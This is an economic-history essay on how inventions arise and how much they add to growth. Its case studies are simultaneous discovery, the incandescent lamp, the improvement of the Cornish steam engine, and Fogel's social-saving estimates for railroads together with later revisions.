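The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued from 1979 that multiples need not reflect a spirit of the age. Suppose that many people work on many possible inventions, and that each attempt has a small, independent chance of success. The number of people who succeed at any given invention then follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of one success per possible invention, 368 out of a thousand possible inventions would have no inventor, 368 would have one, 184 two, 61 three and 15 four.

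Merton's multiples look very similar, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963, with 179 cases of two discoverers, 51 of three and 17 of four. The fit is less impressive than it appears, because nobody has counted the inventions with one inventor or none, so the modeller can choose both the total and the average. Merton also had about four times as many cases with five or more discoverers as the model predicts, probably because some problems attract far more people than others.

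Chance and social conditions can both be part of the explanation, since knowledge and demand can set the average number of successes while luck determines how many people succeed in each case. But the model undermines the argument that multiples show inventions were inevitable. In the example, 184 inventions have two independent inventors, while 368 equally possible inventions have none.

### Inventions that came late

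John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 may have been possible for centuries before he invented it. On a handloom, the weaver passed a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread from one hand to the other between the lengthwise threads, so cloth wider than the weaver's reach needed a second person. Kay put the shuttle on small wheels and ran it along a track, and the weaver knocked it from side to side by jerking a cord. This let one person weave broad cloth, and also made the weaving faster.

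Kay's shuttle was made of wood, cord and a little metal, and it required no scientific knowledge, so a medieval carpenter could have built it. Weaving was thousands of years old, and a great many people had done it every day. Perhaps weavers took the old motion for granted, or did not want to put their assistants out of work, or perhaps somebody did think of the shuttle earlier and left no record. A single case cannot settle which explanation is right, but it shows that available materials, obvious usefulness and many potential inventors are not enough to guarantee an invention.

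More recent technology has similar gaps. The physicist Charles Townes created the maser, a microwave amplifier that preceded the laser, by combining science and equipment that had existed for decades. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on this example, which he took from Joan Bromberg's history of the laser. Lists of multiples don't show such delays, because two people who invent the same thing in the same year could both be doing so a century after it became possible.

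### Usher's four steps

Some historians have given heroic accounts of invention, in which progress depends on exceptional people who see what others cannot. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan went to the other extreme in 1935. From a study of the ship, he concluded that inventions grow as countless details accumulate under social pressure, and that no important invention had required any individual's genius.

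Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian, rejected both in *A History of Mechanical Inventions*, which first appeared in 1929 and which he revised in 1954. He divided an invention into four steps:

1. **Perception of the problem.** Somebody notices that an existing way of meeting a need is unsatisfactory.
2. **Setting the stage.** The elements of a solution, such as materials, instruments and data, come together in front of a person able to use them. Luck often plays a part.
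3. **The act of insight.** That person sees how the elements fit together. The stage makes this possible but does not guarantee it.
4. **Critical revision.** The inventor, or others, work out the idea in detail until it performs reliably.

Usher called the larger process cumulative synthesis. The elements that come together in a major invention are themselves inventions that have passed through the same four steps, so it combines many mostly minor insights from many people. In Usher's account, individuals matter, but no one person is responsible for the whole invention.

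Usher's scheme can account for both inventions made independently by several people and inventions that came late. When many people see the same problem and have the same elements available, several may have the insight at the same time. The elements of the flying shuttle were available for centuries, but either nobody saw the problem or nobody had the insight. The scheme's weakness is that it can be fitted to almost any history after the event. Usher could identify the steps an invention had to pass through, but not how long any of them would take.

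### The incandescent lamp

In 1802 Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow by passing an electric current through it. In the following decades it was clear that arc lamps were too bright for a room and that gas lamps fouled the air. By the mid-1840s inventors had patented lamps with a glowing piece of platinum or carbon inside a glass vessel. But platinum melted if it became slightly too hot, carbon burned away in the air left in the vessel, and current from batteries was expensive.

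Two inventions helped make a better lamp possible. The first was Hermann Sprengel's vacuum pump of 1865, in which drops of mercury fell down a narrow tube, each trapping a little air and carrying it away. It was slow but could produce a far better vacuum than mechanical pumps. The second was the dynamo, which supplied cheaper current in the 1870s. Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, had tried strips of carbonised paper in lamps by about 1860 and given up. He returned to the problem once he had a Sprengel pump, and showed a carbon lamp in public early in 1879. He also learned to heat the carbon during pumping, which drove out gas that would otherwise have spoiled the vacuum.

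Thomas Edison began work on his incandescent lamp in 1878 with platinum and turned to carbon the following autumn. Katznelson and Howells, in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent*, date his patent application to 4 November 1879. In New York, William Sawyer and Albon Man were also working on carbon lamps. Lemley quotes the Supreme Court's remark that "a large number of persons, in various countries" had worked on such lamps in that decade.

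Edison's most distinctive idea was to make the carbon a thin thread with a high electrical resistance, which saved money on copper for the supply wires. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere at 100 volts, while one with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes at 10 volts. The power lost in the wires is the square of the current times their resistance, so with the same wires, the 1-ohm lamp loses a hundred times as much power. Cutting that loss to the level of the 100-ohm lamp would take a hundred times as much copper. Swan's early lamps used a thick carbon rod of low resistance. They gave light, but supplying a city district with them would have been too expensive.

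Whether the lamp was a multiple therefore depends on how one describes it. A carbon lamp in a good vacuum certainly was, but a lamp designed for a large network has a much weaker claim to be one. Lemley understates Edison's part by reducing it to the discovery of a bamboo filament, which came only in 1880, after the patent. He also relies on Sawyer and Man's patent without mentioning that the courts found it invalid, as his critics complained in a summary on IPWatchdog. But the critics overlook Swan when they say that Edison's invention had no simultaneous rival. Swan was making thin filaments himself by the end of 1880.

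According to the same summary, Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted a few hours and Edison's lasted a hundred times longer. Most of that gain came from Usher's fourth step. Edison's first promising carbon thread, in October 1879, burned for about thirteen and a half hours. His laboratory then tried carbonised cardboard and many plant fibres, and its bamboo lamps lasted around 1,200 hours. Rivals carried the revision further. Katznelson and Howells found that lamp patents surged after American courts upheld Edison's in 1891 and 1892, as competitors looked for designs that his claims did not cover. Some of this work helped lead to the tungsten filaments that eventually replaced carbon.

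Without Edison, a usable electric lamp would probably have appeared only a few years later, since Swan was close and many others were trying. Yet even with several teams competing, lamps improved abruptly, with their working life rising nearly ninetyfold in little more than a year. How quickly the lamp changed the economy is a separate question, because customers could use it only where somebody had built a generating station and laid the wires.

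## How much of the gain comes from later improvement?

The electric lamp improved greatly within a year or two of first working. Improvement in the steam pumping engine can be traced over a longer period, because engineers recorded its fuel use for more than a century. They measured its duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raises one foot by burning one bushel of coal. At a duty of 10 million, one bushel lifts 100,000 pounds of water out of a mine 100 feet deep. The average duty was about 5.6 million in 1769, and by the 1840s the best engines in Cornwall exceeded 100 million.

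### From Newcomen to the Cornish engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 had precursors. Denis Papin had already shown that steam condensing in a cylinder lets the atmosphere push a piston down, but his device could not repeat the stroke. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) also describes Thomas Savery's steam pump, patented in 1698, which could suck water up only 20 to 30 feet and push it about as far again, too little for a deep mine.

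Newcomen put the boiler and the cylinder in separate vessels and hung the piston from one end of a rocking beam, with the pump rods at the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down and raised the rods. Because the rods could reach the bottom of the mine, the engine solved the drainage problem. But it used nearly as much fuel as Savery's engine. Nuvolari's *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* reports that Newcomen engines burned 20 to 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and Savery's about 30. Newcomen's breakthrough therefore hardly shows in figures for duty, the work done per unit of coal.

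The cold jet also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to heat again. John Smeaton reduced this and other losses without changing the principle. Around 1770 he built an experimental engine, altered one part at a time, and drew up a table of the best proportions. His improved engines reached 7 to 10 million, and the one he erected in 1772 reached 9.45 million.

Watt found out why such adjustments could bring only limited gains. Keeping the cylinder hot saved coal but made some of the condensing water boil, which spoiled the vacuum, while cooling it enough for a good vacuum wasted coal. His separate condenser solved this by drawing the used steam into a second, cold vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down. His engines did 18 million at first and 26 million once he had settled the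 design.

The Cornish engine, which Richard Trevithick first built in 1812, was essentially Watt's pumping engine running on high-pressure steam. A valve let steam in at the start of the stroke and closed early, sometimes only a tenth of the way through. The trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so each charge of steam did more work. Low-pressure steam can expand only a little, and the boilers of Watt's day could not hold higher pressures. Trevithick's boiler was an iron cylinder with the fire in a tube running through the water, and Cornish engineers commonly ran it at 40 pounds per square inch.

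After 1821 the basic design changed little. Engineers raised the pressure, closed the valve earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. In 1826 Samuel Grose introduced insulation of the hot parts, which raised the best duty above 60 million and then above 80 million. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, reported that since 1821 average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million, and the best from 47 million to over 100 million. He found it difficult to say "precisely when, how or by whom" the improvements had been made.

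### Dividing up the gain

Duty rose almost eighteenfold from the average engine of 1769 to the best of the 1840s. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are a convenient way to divide the total among the steps. A step that multiplies duty by r, within a total ratio of R, gets the share ln r / ln R, so two successive doublings count equally. The share for Watt's condenser is ln(18/9.45) / ln(100/5.59), or 22 per cent. A mine owner might prefer to count the coal saved on a fixed amount of pumping, which gives the early steps a larger share because there was more coal left to save.

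| Change | Duty, millions | Multiplied by | Share of total ratio | Share of coal saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's adjustments | 5.59 to 9.45 | 1.7 | 18% | 43% |
| Watt's condenser | 9.45 to 18 | 1.9 | 22% | 30% |
| Refinement of Watt's engine | 18 to 26 | 1.4 | 13% | 10% |
| High-pressure steam, to 1821 | 26 to 47 | 1.8 | 21% | 10% |
| Small changes after 1821 | 47 to 100 | 2.1 | 26% | 7% |

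Smeaton's adjustments, the refinement of Watt's engine and the changes after 1821 together account for 57 per cent of the ratio and 60 per cent of the coal saved. High-pressure steam is harder to classify. Watt had suggested using the expansion of steam in 1769, but making it profitable required new boilers and pressures that he thought dangerous.

These shares are rough. The calculation starts from an average engine and ends with the best, which exaggerates the total. From average to average, duty rose about ninefold, and Watt's step makes up 29 per cent of that. Smeaton's bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds and the Cornish bushel of Welsh coal 94. Adjusting for this difference lowers the eighteenfold rise to about sixteenfold. The baseline for Watt matters more. It is Smeaton's best engine, which came three years after Watt's patent. Comparing Watt's first engines with the ordinary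 engines of 1769 instead raises his share to 41 per cent.

Duty also leaves out new uses. In the 1780s Watt adapted his engine to turn machinery, by admitting steam on both sides of the piston and using gears to convert the beam's motion into rotation. By 1800 he and his partner Matthew Boulton had built 496 engines, and 62 per cent of them were rotary. Figures for pumping greatly understate what mill owners gained from this change.

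### Watt's patent

Watt's 1769 patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered any engine with a separate condenser and any engine in which steam drove the piston. Cornwall was the best early market, because its copper and tin mines were deep and their coal had to come by sea from Wales. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801. They charged a third of the value of the coal saved compared with a Newcomen engine, so a mine that halved its coal bill owed them a sixth of the old bill.

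Nuvolari argues that the patent greatly harmed innovation. His main example is Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 patented an engine in which steam expanded through two cylinders in turn. In trials in 1791, one of his engines recorded 27.2 million, as good as Watt's. But Hornblower could not add a separate condenser without infringing Watt's patent, and Boulton used his influence in Parliament to defeat Hornblower's request to extend his own patent. After winning in court in 1799, Boulton and Watt forced the remaining users of rival engines to pay.

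Watt's patent clearly raised costs and shut out competitors. Whether it kept a much better engine off the market is less certain, since a second cylinder saves much fuel only at pressures well above those Hornblower used. Trevithick brought out a high-pressure engine around 1800, just as the patent expired, which fits Nuvolari's view. But his engine had no condenser, burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's, and sold because it was small and cheap.

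### Sharing results in Cornwall

Once they no longer owed royalties, Cornish mine owners neglected their engines. In 1811 the three pumping engines at the Dolcoath mine had duties of only 8, 8 and 13 million, much worse than Watt's engines twenty years earlier. That year a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly table listing each participating engine's size, load, coal consumption, duty and engineer. The table became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its compiler, Joel Lean, a respected mine manager. By 1827 the duties of the same three Dolcoath engines had risen to about 30, 35 and 45 million.

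Robert Allen had described a similar practice, which he called collective invention, in a 1983 study of blast furnaces in Cleveland, in north-east England. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmasters there told their competitors how new furnaces were built and how well they performed. If a taller furnace or a hotter blast saved fuel, the next firm to build tried one slightly taller or hotter still. The firms spent little on separate research, but all of them could learn from each new plant.

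Competing mines in Cornwall gave such knowledge away partly because of how they were owned, according to Nuvolari in *Data for engineering design*. Investors usually divided a mine into 64 shares and often held shares in several mines, so an improvement at one was worth more to them if the others copied it. Better pumping also raised the value of the ore that remained underground. The engineers had a different motive, since mines hired them job by job and a high published duty was their best advertisement.

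Patent records fit this account, but less well than they first appear to. Nuvolari first counted 14 Cornish patents among the 873 for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, or 1.6 per cent, a tiny share for the county with the most efficient engines. In a fuller count, Nuvolari found 12 Cornish patents out of 128 up to 1812 and 9 out of 1,007 afterwards, a fall from 9.4 to 0.9 per cent. But the second period is much shorter, and the number of Cornish patents per year actually doubled. The county's share fell because patenting elsewhere grew much faster.

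Individual cases are more persuasive. Trevithick did not patent his 1812 engine, and Grose did not patent his insulation, although a friend advised him to. Arthur Woolf patented a two-cylinder engine in 1804 and tried to charge for it as Boulton and Watt had done, but most mines waited for the patent to expire. Woolf did not patent his important later valve.

### Did the *Reporter* cause the improvement?

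Duty began to climb soon after the *Reporter* appeared, but three possible causes came within twelve years of each other: the end of Watt's patent in 1800, the first reports in 1811, and the high-pressure engines that Woolf and Trevithick erected in 1811 and 1812. The patent's expiry was evidently not enough, because a decade of neglect followed. The effects of the reports and the new engines are much harder to separate. Part of the early rise was also only a recovery to the level that Watt's engines had reached in the 1790s.

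The years after 1821 are better evidence. The main design was already in place, yet average duty nearly doubled through detailed improvements of the kind engineers could learn from one another's results. But Cornish mining was also expanding, and every new engine was a chance to try something. When mining declined after the 1850s, duty stopped rising and slowly fell, although the *Reporter* continued until 1904. Publishing results did little good without new engines to apply them to. To isolate the effect of publication, one would need a district with equally expensive coal and as many new engines, but no published results.

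There is also some doubt about the figures. The Leans calculated duty as follows:

duty = (load of water in the pumps × length of pump stroke × number of strokes) / bushels of coal

The reports did not include measurements of the water that came out, so a leaking pump would have made its engine look more efficient than it was. Bridget Howard, a historian of the reports, has suggested that their real purpose was to promote Woolf's engines, and that Joel's son Thomas favoured Woolf. In 1827 Thomas and his brother John began issuing separate reports. Nuvolari compared the duties of John's engines in the four months before and after the split and found no major change. In a trial in 1825, Woolf's two-cylinder engine had performed no better than a single-cylinder one, with both at about 42 million. Woolf's design cost more to build and maintain, so the result put an end to it. He can hardly have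 controlled the figures if they included a result so damaging to him.

Evidence from outside Cornwall confirms that Cornish engines were as good as reported. In 1838 a London waterworks bought one on condition that it maintain a duty of 90 million for a year. Nuvolari reports that the engineer Thomas Wicksteed measured it at 90.8 million, compared with 40.0 million for a Boulton and Watt engine. Two Watt engines in Cornwall had already reached 32 and 35 million in 1792, so low-pressure engines had improved little in the half-century between.

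### Why the Cornish engine spread slowly

The improved engine remained largely a local success for decades. In *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) asked why Lancashire, where people knew of the Cornish results, kept to Watt's low-pressure engine. Some contemporaries blamed prejudice. Fear of explosions is a weak explanation, because Cornwall recorded no boiler explosions between 1831 and 1850.

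Cheap coal is a better one, at least for the early years. A high-pressure engine cost more to buy, so it paid only where coal was dear enough. The price at which the two types cost the same to run is

p = (difference in yearly capital cost) / (coal saved per year)

In 1841, the annual capital cost of a 40-horsepower mill engine was £4.93 per horsepower for high pressure and £4.05 for low, a difference of 17.6 shillings. The high-pressure engine burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour instead of 14. Over 3,800 working hours it saved about 15.3 tons per horsepower, so it was the better purchase wherever coal cost more than about 1.15 shillings a ton, which was practically everywhere. But an owner who already had a working low-pressure engine had to recover the whole £4.93 from the coal saving, so replacement paid only when coal cost more than about 6.5 shillings a ton.

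Ten or twenty years earlier the choice was less obvious. A mill needed smooth rotation, but a Cornish pumping engine got the most out of expanding steam by moving in violent, uneven strokes. Mill engines therefore had to expand the steam in two cylinders and lost some of the saving. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that the break-even price for mills in about 1835 was 12 shillings, which was more than mills in Lancashire paid. Nuvolari thinks this estimate is too high because it overstates the cost of the boilers.

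He adds that engineers in the two regions had learned to look for different kinds of improvement. Cornish engineers pursued higher pressure and earlier closing of the valve, while Lancashire engineers worked on low-pressure engines and distrusted the Cornish figures, which one of them, Robert Armstrong, dismissed in 1839 as "gross exaggerations". High-pressure engines became common in Lancashire only in the late 1840s, more than thirty years after Trevithick's. Small improvements can add up to a large gain in one region and still have little effect on the national economy.

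### Aircraft, petrol and rayon

Nathan Rosenberg, an economist who studied the history of technology, gave a general reason why so much improvement comes late. Neither science nor testing can fully predict how the parts of a complex, durable machine will behave together under years of strain. People find out by operating it, which he called learning by using. Cornish engines, which ran day and night, are a good example, though Rosenberg took his own examples mainly from aircraft. Airlines learned only from experience how long a jet engine could safely run between overhauls, and manufacturers who had come to know an airframe well could stretch it to carry more passengers. The longest versions of the Douglas DC-8 were some 11 metres longer than the original.

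In 1958 the economist John Enos studied new processes for refining petroleum, including cracking, which breaks heavy oil into petrol. Costs fell by an average of 1.5 per cent a year as each new process replaced its predecessor, and by 4.5 per cent a year as refiners then improved it. These are yearly rates, so each stage's share of the total fall also depends on how long it lasted.

For his 1965 book on DuPont's rayon plants, Samuel Hollander used the company's cost records and classed each technical change as major or minor by how difficult it had seemed beforehand. At most of the plants, minor changes accounted for well over half the cost reduction that came from technical change. But the study begins with plants that were already making rayon, so it compares major and minor improvements with each other, not with the invention of rayon itself.

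### Can the total be divided?

All these calculations credit each step only with the gain that directly followed it, but later gains may also depend on the first step. The Cornish engine had a separate condenser, and perhaps none of the improvements after Watt would have been possible without it. In that case, duty would have stayed at Smeaton's 9.45 million without the condenser, and the whole rise from there to 100 million should be credited to it. This raises its share of the total ratio from 22 to 82 per cent. But duty would also have been far lower without the small changes, so they keep their 57 per cent. The two shares now add up to 139 per cent because some gains are counted twice. Arithmetic can't remove this overlap, because those gains required both the condenser and the small changes.

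The figure of 82 per cent is nevertheless too high, because there were other ways to improve the steam engine. William Symington's engine of 1787 condensed the steam at the bottom of the cylinder, below a floating piston that kept the upper part warm. In trials in 1791 its duty was about 17 million, against 20 to 22 million for Watt's engines at the same mine. Symington may well have owed something to Watt's idea, however. Trevithick's small high-pressure engine, which had no condenser, came within about a fifth of the duty of Watt's.

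Breakthroughs also depend on small improvements. Watt's first full-size engines, which ran in 1776, benefited greatly from a machine that the ironmaster John Wilkinson had developed in 1774. It bored cylinders accurately enough for the piston to hold the steam.

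## Could the economy have done without railroads?

Farmers and merchants could move goods without railroads, just as engineers could save coal without Watt's condenser. An invention's value depends on how much better it is than the next best method. In the early 1960s the American economic historian Robert Fogel devised a measure of this difference, the social saving, and used it to estimate how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads.

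Fogel argued that the railroads' clear victory over the canals by 1890 did not prove that they were of great value to the economy. If railroads had been only a fraction cheaper than canals and otherwise equivalent, they would have taken nearly all the traffic and saved the country very little. He was replying to the many historians who thought the economy obviously could not have done without railroads. W. W. Rostow, for example, had called the railroad "decisive" in starting self-sustaining growth.

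### The social saving

The social saving of railroads in a given year is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without them:

social saving = (unit cost of the alternative − unit cost by railroad) × traffic carried by railroad

Suppose that railroads carry 10 billion ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile) at 1 cent each, and that moving it by boat and wagon would have cost 2 cents per ton-mile. The social saving is $100 million, which would be 2 per cent of a national income of $5 billion.

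Holding traffic fixed normally makes the result too high. At 2 cents, some shipments would no longer be worth making, and a shipper loses less by giving one up than by paying the extra cent. The size of the error depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which traffic falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, traffic halves when the price doubles, and the true loss is ln r / (r − 1) of the social saving, where r is the alternative's price divided by the railroad's. In the example r is 2, so the true loss is 69 per cent of the social saving, or $69 million. If r were 10, it would be 26 per cent. Leunig (2010) pointed out in *Social savings* that the overstatement is therefore worst for macroinventions, which cut prices sharply and create traffic that hardly existed before.

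An overestimate suited Fogel's purpose because, if railroads looked dispensable even when the figure was too high, they would also look dispensable with a more accurate one. But his figure is an upper bound only if prices match costs in the rest of the economy, and later researchers have disputed that they do.

### Fogel's America without railroads

Transport by water was cheap. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses freight rates for this period of 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. At these rates, sending a ton of wheat 300 miles cost $1.89 by rail and $1.47 by water. But for a farm beside a railroad and 20 miles from the nearest wharf, hauling that ton to the boat by wagon would have added $4.62.

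Fogel therefore added the cost of wagon haulage to the water rates. He also added the cost of holding larger inventories, which merchants would have needed because boats were slow and northern canals froze in winter. For farm products shipped between regions, the social saving came to about 1 per cent of national income.

Shipments within regions relied more on wagons, and Fogel made two estimates for them. The first, alpha, assumed that every shipment the railroads had carried would still be made. This gave absurd results for remote farms, where hauling a crop to water by wagon could cost many times what the crop was worth. The second, beta, assumed that farmers would abandon land too far from water and that the country would improve its roads and dig more canals. Fogel planned 37 of these canals, 5,000 miles in all, and worked out their routes and gradients from detailed maps as a canal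 engineer would.

According to National Review, Fogel assumed that a farm could be at most about forty miles from navigable water, and found that 76 per cent of the farmland of 1890 was already within that distance of a waterway, counting abandoned canals. The saving within regions fell as low as 0.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP), depending on which adaptations he allowed.

Fogel then extended the alpha estimate to all freight, by a method that Leunig considers rather crude, and concluded that the total social saving was at most 4.7 per cent of GNP. Wagons accounted for most of the cost of doing without railroads. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income.

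### Other railways, and passengers' time

Albert Fishlow, working at the same time as Fogel, estimated that railroads saved 3.7 per cent of GNP on American freight in 1859. The busy trunk lines contributed only 8 per cent of this total, because they mostly followed routes that already had good water transport. The lines that replaced wagons were the most valuable. Fishlow's figure for 1890 was about double Fogel's. Since two careful studies of the same railroads differed by some $600 million, small differences between the estimates for different countries mean little.

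Gary Hawke estimated that railways saved England and Wales 4.1 per cent of national income on freight in 1865. The saving on passenger travel was harder to estimate. He put it at 1.6 per cent if a first-class carriage was as comfortable as the inside of a stagecoach, but 5.8 per cent if it was as comfortable as a hired private carriage, which cost about six times as much as the stagecoach.

Hawke gave no value to passengers' time because he reasoned that most workers could not choose their hours, and so could not use the time saved to earn more. But people will pay to save time even when they cannot use it to earn. In the United States, boats were cheaper than trains for passengers, as Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton noted in 1972, but people overwhelmingly took the train. Comparing fares alone would imply that passenger railroads had made Americans worse off.

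*Time is money* (Leunig 2006) estimates that by 1912 railways saved British passengers the equivalent of 14 per cent of national income, with 10 percentage points from time and 4 from fares. Leunig valued working time at what it cost the employer, and leisure and commuting time at half the take-home wage. He argued that without trains most third-class passengers would have walked. A railway manager told Parliament around 1840 that handloom weavers travelling to Manchester each week saved at least half a day by taking the train.

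Without the railways, measured output would have fallen by much less than 14 per cent, because GDP does not include leisure. People also would not have walked many of the journeys they made by train, and allowing for this reduces the gain to passengers to about 6 per cent.

Coatsworth (1979), in *Indispensable Railroads in a Backward Economy*, argued that the amount railroads saved on each ton of freight depended mainly on whether a country already had cheap water transport. Mexico had few navigable rivers and canals, and his estimates of the saving there are several times those for American or British freight, and close to what Fogel had calculated for a United States with only wagons.

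| Estimate | Country and year | Traffic | Social saving, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishlow | United States, 1859 | Freight | 3.7 |
| Fogel | United States, 1890 | Freight | at most 4.7 |
| Hawke | England and Wales, 1865 | Freight | 4.1 |
| Leunig | England and Wales, 1912 | Passengers, including time | 14 |
| Coatsworth | Mexico, 1910 | Freight | 25 to 39, depending on assumptions |

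A low figure can also have other causes. The estimate for China in 1933 is only 0.5 per cent. Good rivers may explain this, but China may also have built too few lines, or traded too little between regions, for railways to save much. The formula multiplies the saving per ton by the traffic, so railways must have been heavily used for a small result to show that there was a good substitute.

### What the calculation leaves out

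Some objections concern the prices Fogel used. He relied on freight rates because records of costs are scarce, but if railroads charged more than their costs, using rates understates the resources they saved. It is also unclear what canals would have charged if they had carried all the traffic of 1890. Their costs might have risen with congestion or fallen with larger boats.

Other objections concern benefits outside transport. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap freight lets factories produce on a larger scale, and that if this lowers their costs, the gain could be ten times the social saving. David named no industries in which this had happened. Leunig suggests the mail-order firm Sears as an example. Its catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897, and the firm could hardly have served its customers by canal.

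Cheap transport also lets firms move closer together and become more productive by sharing workers and suppliers. Railroads seem to have added little to this effect in Britain because, as Crafts notes, canals had already allowed industry to concentrate in Birmingham and Manchester. The effect may have been larger in a country whose cities were still forming.

The social saving also omits any inventions that the railroads prompted. Patenting rose in the American counties that railroads reached, though some of the increase came from lower-quality patents. Nobody has put a convincing value on this effect, or on the management methods that railroad companies developed.

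The social saving also omits a gain that arises when firms have market power. A firm with little competition keeps output low to hold its price above its costs. If cheaper freight leads it to expand, customers value the extra goods at more than they cost to make, and this difference is the omitted gain. Crafts estimated that it might add about 10 per cent to the benefits of better transport in Britain in the late 1990s. Recent estimates for nineteenth-century America are far higher.

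### Measuring market access

Historians cannot measure the national effect of railroads simply by comparing counties that had them with counties that did not. A new line may draw business away from one county to another, and it also helps places hundreds of miles away that can now reach new customers. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its title with Fogel's book, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access. In its simplest form, the market access of county o is

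MA(o) = sum over all other counties d of τ(o,d)^(−θ) × population of d

Here τ is the price of goods from o when delivered to d, divided by their price at the factory or farm, and θ measures how strongly trade falls as τ rises. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put θ at about 3 and the average price of a ton of goods at $38.70. For the farm in the earlier example, τ for delivery to a city 300 miles away is 1.05 by rail and 1.16 by wagon and boat. Without the railroad, that city's population would count for about a quarter less in the farm's market access.

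This approach also helps with the problem that companies may have built lines towards places that were going to grow anyway. Distant railroads can change a county's market access, so researchers can control for local track and still estimate the effect of better access.

Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how farmland values rose with market access, then recalculated every county's access without railroads. Farmland is a useful measure because it cannot move, so if workers and capital can go wherever they earn most, the gains from a better location end up in the price of land. They found that without railroads, American farmland in 1890 would have lost 60 per cent of its value. Because income from farmland was a small part of the economy, the annual loss was 3.2 per cent of GNP, within Fogel's bound. Unlike Fogel, they found that extra canals and better roads would have recovered little of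 the loss.

### Why a later estimate is so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg applied the same method to manufacturing but dropped the assumption that prices match costs. In census records for 1860, 1870 and 1880, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. If output grows in proportion to inputs, another $80 of inputs would have produced another $100 of goods. Firms may have failed to expand because they had market power or could not borrow. Whatever the reason, each expansion that railroads encouraged produced goods worth more than the inputs used, and this gain came on top of the saving in freight.

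Their county data fit this account. Where market access rose by 24 per cent more than elsewhere, manufacturing productivity, which they define as revenue minus the cost of inputs, rose by about 20 per cent more. Most of this increase came from factories using more inputs. Their revenue from a given quantity of inputs rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg then used a model of trade between counties to estimate the effect of removing the railroads of 1890. If the population could shrink until workers were as well off as before, GDP would have fallen by 26.7 per cent. A rough calculation accounts for most of this loss. Across the economy, the gap between revenue and input costs averaged 13.2 cents per dollar of revenue. Inputs would have fallen by 1.11 in logarithms, or about two-thirds, and total sales were 1.6 times GDP because firms sell to one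 another. Multiplying 0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 gives a fall in GDP of 0.234 in logarithms, or about 21 per cent. The rest of the loss arises because activity would have shifted away from the counties with the largest gaps.

The gap is the only reason the result differs from earlier work. If it were zero, the total loss would equal the direct saving in transport. Fogel reasoned that letting traffic shrink could only reduce the estimated loss, so his estimate was an upper bound. That bound no longer holds if the gap is positive, because the lost activity was then worth more than it cost, and the loss grows as more of it disappears.

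The figure of 26.7 per cent is best read as an extreme case. It applies to an America with two-thirds fewer people, and most of the missing people would presumably have lived elsewhere. If the population stays the same, the loss is 5.5 per cent. Adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the direct cost of moving farm products brings it to 8.2 per cent, about three times Fogel's figure. Even this probably omits part of the loss, because workers' real wages fall by a third in the same simulation. If the United States had lacked only its immigrants and their children, who made up a third of its population, the loss would be 14 per cent.

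The case that Fogel's method missed a real benefit is strong, but the size of that benefit is much less certain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no comparable records for farms, so they assumed that farming in each county was as distorted as manufacturing. If only manufacturing was distorted, their estimate falls from 26.7 per cent to 16.5 per cent. Some of the apparent surplus may also have been a reward for risk, which the census did not record as a cost.

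Their results on canals are firmer. Fogel's 37 canals would have reduced the loss only from 26.7 to 23.5 per cent. If the railroads had remained but charged double their rates, the loss would have been 8.7 per cent.

None of these estimates implies a sudden change in the economy. Spread over the sixty years from 1830 to 1890, a gain of 4.7 per cent adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, and recovering a loss of 26.7 per cent adds about 0.5. The benefits also arrived gradually. With only the railroads of 1860, productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6 per cent lower, and with only those of 1880 it would have been 2.6 per cent lower.

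### Dispensable one at a time

Fogel set out to show that railroads were not indispensable to American growth, a narrower claim than that they were unimportant. If a widely used invention has a small social saving, people had a close substitute for it, usually another invention. Canals and steamboats could have replaced American railroads, and railroads could equally have replaced the boats for most long-distance freight at little extra cost.

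Railroads and water transport could therefore each look dispensable while the other remained. On Fogel's own figures, losing the railroads alone would have cost at most 4.7 per cent of GNP, but losing them with no water transport to fall back on would have cost more than a third of national income. For the same reason, adding up the separate social savings of many inventions does not give the cost of losing them all at once.

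## How much did steam add to British growth?

Nick von Tunzelmann applied Fogel's social saving to the steam engine in a 1978 book. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports his estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the engine, a loss of roughly a month's growth at the rate of the time. Replacing every steam engine in the country with water or wind power would have cost about 0.2 per cent of national income. His estimates used a count of 1,330 engines built during the eighteenth century, which John Kanefsky and John Robey soon raised to about 2,500. Even doubled, his estimate would be below half a per cent.

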